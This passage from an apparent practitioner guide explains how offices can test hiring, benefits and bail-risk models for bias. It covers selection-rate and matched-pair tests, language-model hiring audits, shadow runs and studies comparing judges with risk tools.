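A practitioner can often identify the label without access to the model's code. The supplier's accuracy report is a good place to start, because the supplier has to measure accuracy against some outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues mention that the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used health models, including the one they studied, by how well each predicted cost. A hospital manager could have learned from that evaluation that "health risk" meant expected spending.

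If the documents are vague, the office may be able to work out from the scores what the model was trained to predict. It lists the outcomes the model might predict, then checks whether each is about equally common, or equally high, among people from different groups with similar scores. In the middle of the range of health scores, care went on to cost nearly the same for Black patients ($5,147 a year) as for white patients ($4,995). The two groups differed much more in illness at the same score, which suggests that the model was predicting cost rather than illness.

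This method gives strong evidence but not proof. Two closely related outcomes may both fit the scores, and a poor model's scores may fit none of the outcomes. An office with few cases will have too few people at each score to compare, so it should ask the supplier for the same breakdown from a larger set of customers. If the scores follow past decisions much more closely than later outcomes, the model was probably trained to predict decisions.

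### Language models without a single label

A general language model, the kind behind chatbots, was not trained on a label for the office's task. Its developer trains it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, then adjusts it, partly with ratings of its answers. None of this training defines a good nurse or an honest claim. When an office asks the model to score applicants out of ten, the written instructions and any scoring guide define what a good applicant is. Where these are vague, the model relies on patterns from its training.

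The same distinctions between labels apply to the instructions. Asking whether an experienced manager would hire this person can lead the model to reproduce managers' habits, as can pasting in examples of past decisions. Asking whether the applicant has held a nursing licence for two years leaves much less room for bias, because anyone can check the answer against the file. "Good cultural fit" is a very loose criterion, so it leaves much more. If the supplier has trained the model further on the office's past decisions, those decisions are again a label.

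The office cannot tell what chance of success a score of eight out of ten from such a model represents until it compares scores with outcomes. The model's written reasons don't reliably show what it relied on, because it can produce a plausible explanation for a score that depended on something else. Changing the model's instructions or version can change the criterion it applies, so the office should keep a record of both.

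### Questions for a supplier

An evasive answer may only mean that the salesperson does not know, in which case the office should ask to speak to someone who does.

- What recorded event or quantity does the model predict, and over what period? "It predicts need" or "it predicts risk" describes the purpose and suggests that the label is a proxy the supplier would rather not discuss.
- Who created that record, and could their own judgement have affected it? "It's objective historical data" often means past decisions, or a measure such as arrests.
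- Which cases did you train on, and how did you treat those whose outcome nobody observed? "We used all the cases" suggests that the supplier may have counted unknown outcomes as if nothing had happened.
- Among people with the same score, how does the outcome we care about differ between groups? "The model doesn't use race" avoids the question, and the same was true of the health model that favoured white patients. An overall accuracy figure suggests that nobody has checked.
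- Which other labels did you try, and who would have been selected under each? "This one was the most accurate" may mean that it was the easiest to predict.
- If the product uses a language model, which version is it, and may we read the full instructions and examples? "That's proprietary" means that the office would be adopting a criterion it has never seen. "The AI works out what matters" suggests that nobody has set one.

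## Testing a model you cannot open

A supplier may answer every question honestly and still be wrong about how its model treats one office's cases. The office can check by comparing the model's inputs with its outputs. The easiest check is to compare selection rates between groups, which needs only existing records and a spreadsheet. The most demanding is a shadow run, in which the model scores live cases for months while staff decide without seeing the scores.

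### Selection rates by group and by job

The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a hiring model passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines conflict with federal employment law, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has since sent the White House a plan to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected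 date. The ratio is still a convenient measure of a gap, whatever its role in court.

With small numbers, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by luck. Suppose a model passes 30% of both groups in the long run, and an office has 100 applicants from each. A given group's ratio will still come out below 0.8 about 15% of the time. The office should therefore also check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain:

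z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. Chance alone produces a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time.

A small sample can also hide a real gap. For an 80% chance of detecting one at that threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

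Distinguishing a 30% selection rate from a 24% rate requires 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036, or about 855 people per group. The required sample size rises steeply as selection becomes rarer, even if the ratio of the two rates stays at 0.80.

| Selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 48% | 267 |
| 30% and 24% | 855 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,210 |

It is tempting to combine several jobs or offices to reach these numbers, but pooling can make a gap disappear.

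| | Group W passed | Group B passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 = 50% | 35 of 100 = 35% | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 = 40% | 96 of 200 = 48% | 0.83 |
| Both jobs pooled | 140 of 300 = 47% | 131 of 300 = 44% | 0.94 |

In job 1, the ratio is well below 0.8 and z is about 2.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled ratio of 0.94 looks harmless because group B does better in job 2, where most of its members applied, but that doesn't help group B applicants who want job 1. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

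Pooling can also raise a false alarm. If half of each group passed for job 1 and a fifth of each passed for job 2, the same 600 applicants would have pooled pass rates of 40% for W and 30% for B. The ratio would be 0.75 even though both groups had the same pass rate within each job.

### Four million applications to one supplier

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pooling error on a large scale. They obtained the records of pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those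 of random people in its database. The training label was therefore close to a past hiring decision. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model did not recommend.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest pooled ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported that pooled results raised no concern. Bommasani and colleagues instead examined each position that had at least 30 applicants of known race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

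By that standard, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. These positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. But only about 40% of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers expect their figures to understate the problem.

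The supplier had tried to prevent this. It aimed to remove bias from every model, and an outside study it funded found that seven of its models were constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. An office should still count results among its own applicants, because they may differ from the people in the supplier's training data.

The researchers could also follow applicants across employers. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for rejection by all ten, more than would be expected if the models had judged independently. The models reused a person's stored game results for up to 330 days, so similar models tended to reject the same people. In the 83,000-application experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if employers had decided independently. Repeated rejection does additional harm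 that no employer can see in its own records.

Selection rates show only the raw gap between groups. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not calculate how much of the gap was unwarranted disparity. Equal rates don't prove that a model is fair either, since it could select the same share of two groups while choosing well in one and almost at random in the other.

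### What New York City's mandatory audits have revealed

New York City requires employers to run this kind of test. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the results are public. The auditor must calculate selection rates and adverse impact ratios by race, sex and combinations of the two. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to access the model, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

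The law has made some selection rates by race and sex public, but not many. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, a missing report may mean that an employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

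The city did little to close the gap. State auditors called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city's review of the bias audits was also inadequate, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More reports may appear now that the enforcing agency has extra staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale expects these changes to bring more aggressive investigations, according to its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

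A published report can still miss a serious gap. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers, which is what made the pymetrics results look harmless. For tools that produce a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores.

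Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to one group. The ratio of the groups' above-median rates is a perfect 1.0, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview nobody from the other group. A practitioner who receives a report based on the median should ask for each group's rate at the cut-off the employer will use, separately for each job.

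### Matched inputs

A matched-input test applies the method of matched job applications to software. The office submits each file to the model twice, changing only a name or another marker of group membership.

This takes far fewer cases than comparing selection rates because each file is compared with itself. Pairs in which both copies get the same result reveal nothing about the direction of bias, so only the changed pairs count. If b pairs change against a group and c pairs change in its favour, then:

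z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose an office runs 1,000 pairs, and the decision changes against a group in 40 and in its favor in 15. Then z is 25/√55, or about 3.4, which is clear evidence of bias, although the gap in selection rates is only 2.5 percentage points. Detecting a gap that size between unmatched groups, such as 30% versus 27.5%, would take about 5,100 people in each group. With matched pairs whose decisions change this often, about 690 pairs give the same chance of detecting it.

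If the model returns a score, the office can also average the score differences within pairs. The average can reveal a shift too small to change many decisions today but large enough to matter if the office moves the cut-off.

A name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race, so the test needs many different names from each group. The test also works only if the office swaps a marker that the model uses. A bail tool that uses only age and criminal history will pass any test that swaps names. The pymetrics games contained no names to swap, so this test could not have found the gaps in the selection rates. If a model uses postcodes, an office could swap those instead. But a postcode may also carry relevant information, such as local rents in a housing claim, which makes a changed result harder to interpret.

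### Audits of language models that screen applicants

Language models suit matched tests well because anyone with access can submit thousands of files cheaply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real entry-level jobs. Only the name differed within each pair, and the model answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

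The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost the same as the average that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

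Even models from the same developer differed. A small Llama model from July 2024 had the 3.01-point gap, while a larger one released four months later had no clear racial gap. An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next. An office could have caught the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 pairs, which would have produced about 40 changes one way and 18 the other. Detecting the smallest clear gap among the newer models, 0.61 points, would take several thousand pairs.

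These tests were much simpler than real hiring. Each posting gave only the company, job title, location and date, and the models had to answer in one word. Adding more information can change the results. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias failed once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

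The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how a model scores candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. Advertisements written in assertive, "agentic" language lowered the scores of female candidates, and warmer language partly reversed this. Wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-white candidates by more. However, the main cause was an explicit label of the candidate's group, which a real CV seldom contains.

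Keita and colleagues also ran their own test, on five mostly older models. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked the models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. This held whether the prompt told the model to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior specialist with fairness training.

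The male and female versions differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. A man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers also paired male names with female wording, and female names with male wording, for 300 of the CVs. Male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An office that changes several markers at once will not know which one the model responded to.

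The direction of bias can also depend on the task. A DeepSeek model in the audit by Gao and colleagues offered women interviews 2.12 points more often than men, while the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues tested gave the male versions higher salaries. An office should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, with its own instructions and advertisements, and measure the output that will affect people. Published audits of other set-ups can suggest what to look for, but they can't show that the office's own set-up is unbiased.

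### Cases with known answers

A matched pair can show that two equivalent people got different results, but not which result was correct. To check correctness, the office needs cases whose answer it already knows, such as old cases that a full investigation settled or invented ones in which the rules allow only one answer.

If a benefit has an income limit, for example, a claim just under the limit and an otherwise identical claim just over it should get different results. Reordering the documents in a claim should not change the result. Checks like these can show that a model ignores a decisive fact or reacts to an irrelevant one.

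The office can also use settled cases to estimate error rates by group. To distinguish a false-positive rate of 10% from one of 20%, it needs about 200 claims it knows to be honest from each group. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 1% on similar cases, which is 500 mistakes a year in an office that handles 50,000 claims.

The supplier may have trained the model on the same past cases, which would make it look better than it is. Testing on cases that closed after training finished avoids that problem, but not the problem of selective labels. Cases with a settled answer also tend to be easier than the ones staff argue about, so the model will probably make more mistakes in ordinary use than in the test.

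### Repeated runs of the same case

Unlike a fixed statistical formula, a language model may give different results for the same file. Keita and colleagues note that even setting the model's randomness to zero does not guarantee identical answers. The office can check by submitting the same files twice and counting how many results change. If 30 of 300 change, the results in those cases depend partly on chance.

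Running many files twice is better than running a few files many times. If none of 300 files gets a different result on the second run, probably fewer than 1% of such files would. Ten identical results for a single file are much weaker evidence, because a model that gave that file a different result a quarter of the time would still produce ten identical results about 6% of the time.

Running identical files repeatedly also helps to interpret a matched-input test. If 1,000 matched pairs produce 28 changes against a group and 27 in its favour, the model may be unstable, but there is no sign that it is biased. If the results for identical files change about as often, instability is the likely explanation.

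A model with a stable bias will still pass this test.

### Shadow runs

Prepared test files are usually complete and tidy, unlike the cases an office receives every day. In a shadow run, the model scores live cases, but the scores don't affect anyone. The run can show that a field is often blank, that records arrive too late to be used, or that the model would flag three times as many cases as the office can investigate. It also gives selection rates for the people the office serves. Staff must not see the scores, or their decisions will no longer show what they would have done without the model.

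The main drawback is the time it takes. An office that handles 60 cases a week, split evenly between two groups, needs about 29 weeks to reach the 855 people per group required to detect a gap between 30% and 24%. If only one case in five comes from the smaller group, detecting the same gap takes about 2,560 cases, or nearly ten months.

A quicker but weaker option is to have the supplier score past cases. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to do this for 1,000 past applicants, and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. At least 52 of the models recommended each applicant, so people who had been turned down everywhere they applied might have passed elsewhere. Scoring old files can reveal such differences between models, but not faults in the office's current data.

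A shadow run has no effect on decisions, so it cannot show how staff would react to the scores. It also cannot show how many of the model's errors people would challenge, because nobody receives its results. The problem of selective labels remains, since outcomes are still observed only in cases where the human decision allows it.

### What outside testing cannot establish

Outside tests can show that a model treats a group worse without showing why, or whether a fairer model would work as well. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models that met the same business need. In American employment law, adverse impact can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make a tool unlawful. Courts are still deciding such claims. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed claims against the software company Workday to proceed.

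Testing is also limited to the groups and markers an office thinks of. In the pymetrics data, 25.87% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black applicants as a whole. When race and gender were combined, 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. A small group can fare badly without this showing in the overall figures, and most offices have too few cases to examine many such combinations.

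The results also apply only to the version the office tested. A supplier can change the model, its instructions or the cut-off at any time, and a test account may not have the same settings as the live product. The office's contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, and the office can keep a fixed set of test files to rerun after each one. A model that passes every time may still be no better than the staff it would replace.

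## Comparing people and the model on the same cases

Ideally, an office would have its staff and the model decide the same cases and then count each side's mistakes. Selective labels prevent a full count. Old records can be used to test the model's decisions where it is stricter than the staff, but mostly not where it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. If an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, D'Amour could check whether the borrower repaid. If the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

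### Matching the release rate

Suppose a court assigns cases in rotation, so two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900 and the strict judge 800. A researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 100 that the model rates riskiest, 45 of whom failed to return for trial.

| | Released | Failed to return | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 | 15% |
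| Strict judge | 800 | 112 | 14% |
| Lenient judge, minus the model's 100 riskiest | 800 | 90 | 11.25% |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge and had 23 fewer failures. If the model had selected the 100 additional people to jail, there would have been 45 fewer failures than under the lenient judge. Every outcome in the comparison is known because the model selects only from people the lenient judge released. Holding the release rate equal matters because anyone can reduce failures by jailing more people.

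The 11.25% is the combined result of a lenient judge and then a model, since the judge had already jailed 100 people. It doesn't show whether the model would have been right to release any of them. The comparison also fails if the strict judge gets harder cases, or if the developer trained the model on the cases used to test it. And 1,000 cases per judge are too few to rule out chance. The difference between 112 and 90 failures gives a z of about 1.66 by the formula for comparing two rates. With 2,000 cases each and the same rates, z would be about 2.3.

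*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to bail records from New York City. In its simulation, a trained model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the only risk New York asked its judges to consider. The model could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

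Those headline figures required more than the same-release-rate method. The simulated model re-ranked all defendants, including those judges had jailed, so the researchers had to use the records of similar defendants who were released to estimate how the jailed ones would have behaved. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the database didn't record, the estimate overstates the model's performance.

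Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. It too did better than the judges, probably because it did not repeat their one-off lapses.

### Testing judges one at a time

A judge who disagrees with a model is not necessarily mistaken, because the judge may care more about keeping people out of jail or may have noticed something in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled all the judges, so they had to assume that the judges shared the same priorities and had equally useful private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) drops that assumption and tests each judge separately. The test allows for case information that only the judge saw, as the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains in a report on the same New York data. It finds a mistake only when no such information, combined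 with accurate predictions, could explain the judge's decisions.

The test checks whether a judge released riskier defendants while jailing safer ones. Within a group such as young white defendants, it compares people released despite a high predicted risk with people jailed despite a low one. If the released people failed to appear in court more often than the jailed people possibly could have if released, the judge has misjudged the risk.

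The test uses outcomes from more lenient judges to calculate the highest possible failure rate among jailed people. In the example above, the lenient judge's 1,000 defendants included 135 known failures and 100 people with unknown outcomes, so at most 235 would have failed. The strict judge's 1,000 defendants were similar, and 112 of those released failed, so at most 123 of the 200 people in jail would have failed, or 61.5%. At least 23 would have failed, or 11.5%, assuming none of the lenient judge's 100 unknown cases would have. This range is wide, but calculating it doesn't require guessing what the judge knew.

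In Rambachan (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the test covered the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. After correcting for the number of tests, it found systematic mistakes by between 20% and 32% of them, depending on which characteristics could affect a judge's priorities. The often-quoted "at least 20% of judges" therefore refers to five of these 25 judges. It is a minimum because some judges may make mistakes too small for the test to detect. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, two groups that judges treated too much alike.

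Rambachan then simulated replacing the judges who had failed the test. He scored the results by combining the failure rate among released defendants with the share of people jailed, and assumed the worst about the missing outcomes. When the model took over only the very high-risk and very low-risk cases, results were never worse than the judges' and up to 20% better. When it took over every case, the results depended on how much weight jailing received, and were up to 25% worse under some weights. These judges seem to have had useful information about medium-risk cases that the model lacked.

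### Estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved

None of this shows whether judges or models treat groups equally. To measure unwarranted disparity, researchers also need to know how the people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released.

Arnold and colleagues solve this by imagining a judge who releases everybody. That judge would have no missing outcomes, and if cases were assigned randomly, the failure rate among the judge's defendants would be the rate for the whole population. No real judge releases everybody, so they estimate this rate from the pattern across real judges. In the example, the failure rate rises from 14% to 15% as the release rate rises from 80% to 90%. Extending that line to 100% gives a failure rate of 16%, or 160 people in every 1,000.

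Researchers can now split the lenient judge's record by true outcome. Of the 160 people who would fail to return, the judge released 135, or 84%. Of the 840 who would return, the judge released 765, or 91%. Researchers repeat the calculation for each racial group, then compare release rates between Black and white defendants who would return, and between those who would not. The unwarranted disparity is the average of these two gaps, weighted by how common each outcome is.

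For New York, the method suggests that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if everyone had been released. At least 87% of judges showed some unwarranted disparity, and stricter judges tended to show more. Adjusting for recorded facts such as criminal history and type of charge would have made the disparity look 17% smaller, because part of it arises through those facts.

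To measure a model in the same way, Arnold and colleagues needed to know, of the defendants who would misbehave, how many the model would release. For each judge, they counted the defendants who misbehaved after the judge released them and whom the model would also have released. They then extended the line through these counts to a 100% release rate, as before. They tested the trained model described earlier and a simpler formula inspired by a widely used risk tool. Both had to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did.

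| | Raw gap in release rates | Unwarranted disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Simpler formula | 9.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Trained model | 10.4 points | 7.9 points |

By the paper's headline figure, unwarranted disparity made up 77% of the trained model's gap, compared with 62% of the judges'. The simpler formula was only a little better than the trained model, so an office can't avoid the problem by choosing a checklist.

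The weak point is the extended line, which runs beyond most of the data. The trained model's disparity was between 7.9 and 8.6 points using a straight line and two kinds of curve, so the choice of shape made little difference here. That choice could matter a great deal in a court where even the most lenient judge jails half of the defendants.

The single figure also doesn't show which defendants gain and which lose. The published estimates imply that, among defendants who would have attended court and avoided rearrest, the model would release roughly 85% of white defendants and 83% of Black defendants. Among those who would have missed court or been rearrested, it would release about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Most of the disparity therefore comes from extra leniency towards white defendants in the second group. An agency concerned mainly with needless jailing might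 find this less troubling than the overall figure, although the treatment would still be unequal.

The same measurements could also be used to correct judges instead of replacing them. In another simulation, Arnold and colleagues set release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges, which reduced the average disparity by 36%. Such quotas would raise legal questions.

### The Dane County trial

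The New York studies rely on old records and simulated decisions, but the Dane County trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues randomised live cases. The judge chose between releasing people on a signed promise to return and requiring cash bail. In each case, the judge had a 50% chance of seeing the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. Defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen one, so the recommendation could affect their behaviour only through the judge's decision. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

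Randomisation makes it possible to measure how the advice changes the number of errors without knowing how everyone would have behaved. Both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a promise. Nobody knows that share, so the total number of people who faced unnecessary cash bail can't be measured in either half. But if the judge released 20 more such people per 1,000 after seeing the recommendation, then 20 fewer per 1,000 faced unnecessary cash bail.

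Ben-Michael and colleagues report that showing the judge the tool's recommendation changed decisions little. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24% when the judge had. The share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly, either overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants.

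No court ever let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could only calculate a best and a worst case for how it would perform. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the judge and the tool agreed 659 times and would have made the same errors. In another 195, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash bail and the tool recommended release, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved without cash bail.

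If a quarter of the 195 were rearrested, the same rate as in the trial as a whole, the tool would have been right in 49 cases and wrong in 146. The table shows how the number of errors would change if the tool replaced the judge.

| | If none of the 89 would have been rearrested | If all 89 would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary cash bail | 57 more | 146 more |
| Release followed by rearrest | 49 fewer | 40 more |
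| All errors | 8 more | 186 more |

Even in its best case, the tool would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on 57 more people. It might have made almost the same total number of errors as the judge.

The published ranges support the same conclusion. They are narrower because they use both halves of the trial, and they also allow for sampling error. Letting the tool decide would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail and a higher total error rate among non-white defendants. For defendants as a whole, the total error rate would clearly have been higher when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent offence, but the difference was uncertain when the outcome was rearrest. The better arrangement therefore depends partly on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a rearrest.

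The trial offers some support for using a tool in extreme cases. The researchers found that showing the recommendation would help only when the scores for missed court dates and new crime were relatively high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. Limiting the advice to those cases would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point, and the analysis uses interim data from around 40% of the cases enrolled.

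### Tests of language models

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, to decide the same cases. It would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about current models. Llama 3 also received only the facts that the Public Safety Assessment uses. It did not see police reports or defence lawyers' letters, where a language model might have an advantage over a formula.

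*Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (Farber, 2025) compared versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with human experts, using a standard guide for assessing the risk of violence. The models gave higher risk scores than the experts and agreed with one another more than the experts did. They put more weight on a person's history, while the experts paid more attention to recent improvement. The cases were invented, so there were no outcomes to check the scores against.

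*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (2026) tested how well more recent models judged whether people could manage their own legal affairs. The models agreed substantially with boards of medical specialists, though less in borderline cases. Measuring agreement with experts helps check that a model is not wildly wrong, but it cannot show that the model is better than the experts, because every disagreement counts against the model, even when the experts were wrong.

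The Dane County method would allow a better test. The trial's data are public, so a researcher could repeat the Llama 3 comparison without a new trial by asking a current model to decide the same cases. The judge's decisions and the known outcomes would stay the same.

### Why the studies disagree

The New York model was trained on a huge number of cases, while Dane County used a checklist of nine factors. This difference may explain less of the model's success than it seems to. One common measure of a risk tool is the chance that it rates a random person who fails as riskier than a random person who doesn't, where 50% is no better than guessing. A review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values of 64% to 73% for six pretrial tools, most of them simple. The trained model in Rambachan's New York study reached 69%. These figures come from different populations, so the comparison isn't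 conclusive, but they don't suggest that checklists are far worse at ranking people.

The cut-off probably matters more. In the 943 Dane County cases without advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 344 people and the judge required it for 238. A decision-maker that much harsher will usually produce more false positives, however well it ranks people. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges and model at the same release rate, so their result reflects ranking alone. The Dane County result applies to the tool at the cut-off the county used, and a higher cut-off might have done better. An office comparing its own staff with a model should try a cut-off that selects as many people as the staff do.

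The studies also differ in the judges they cover. New York had hundreds of judges, some of them demonstrably poor at judging risk, while the Dane County trial compared a single judge's decisions with and without advice. A model that would help five of New York's 25 busiest judges might not help a good judge, so a finding from one court shouldn't be assumed to hold in another.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Rambachan's main results concern missed court dates, Arnold and colleagues count either a missed date or a rearrest, and the main Dane County results concern rearrest. A judge may predict one outcome well and another poorly. A model can also appear accurate on rearrest partly because it predicts police activity.

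The New York studies' findings on race can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues found that an agency could use a model to narrow racial gaps if it chose its release rules with that aim. Arnold and colleagues found that a model nobody had adjusted for race would widen the gaps between people with the same true outcome. An agency that installs a model without any adjustment should expect something closer to the second result.

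### What an office can do without random assignment

Many offices assign cases more randomly than they realise. New York's judges work to a rota, so researchers compared only judges who sat in the same courtroom on the same kind of shift in the same month. They then checked whether defendants' ages, charges and records differed between strict and lenient judges. An office can run the same check on its own staff. If one official's cases are plainly harder than their colleagues', the office should not use the same-release-rate method.

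The best-case and worst-case calculation needs no random assignment, because it compares the staff and the model on the same cases. Suppose a small lender's staff approved 600 of 1,000 applications. The model would have refused 80 of those borrowers, 36 of whom defaulted and 44 of whom repaid, so it would have made 8 more errors than the staff on these loans. The model would also have approved 50 people whom the staff refused. In total, the model makes 42 fewer errors than the staff if all 50 would have repaid, and 58 more if all 50 would have defaulted.

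That range is too wide to decide anything, but the break-even point is more useful. The two sides make equally many errors if 21 of the 50 (42%) would have defaulted. The lender can compare this with the default rate among borrowers with similar scores whom the staff approved. If that rate was 12%, the refused applicants would need to be more than 3.5 times as risky for the model to do worse. Rambachan used a similar limit as an alternative to relying on lenient judges, assuming that jailed defendants were at most a certain number of times as likely to miss court as released ones. Experienced staff can often judge whether such a multiple is believable, and they should do so before they see which answer favours the model.

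The office should repeat the calculation for each group, because a model can reduce errors overall while increasing them for one group. To measure the model's unwarranted disparity, the office may have to use only the people who were approved, such as released defendants or hired applicants. In New York, this shortcut understated the trained model's disparity by 1.2 points out of 7.9. That error is tolerable, but judges there released nearly three-quarters of defendants. An employer that hires one applicant in 50 has no reason to expect such a small error.

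Collecting some of the missing outcomes is better than making assumptions about them. A lender can approve a small random share of the applicants it would narrowly have refused, and an employer can interview a few applicants whom both the staff and the model rejected. A benefits office can investigate a random sample of claims that nobody flagged. A court can't release people by lottery, but it can randomize which cases come with a recommendation, as Dane County did.

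## How machine errors go unchallenged

Comparing staff and a model on the same cases shows how many mistakes each makes, but not how many someone corrects. The catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that someone finds and corrects. An official can correct a model's error before the decision goes out, and the person affected can contest it afterwards. A model that makes fewer errors than the staff can still do more lasting harm if hardly anyone catches its errors.

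### Why staff accept wrong results

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The timing of the advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice distorted their judgements, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view.

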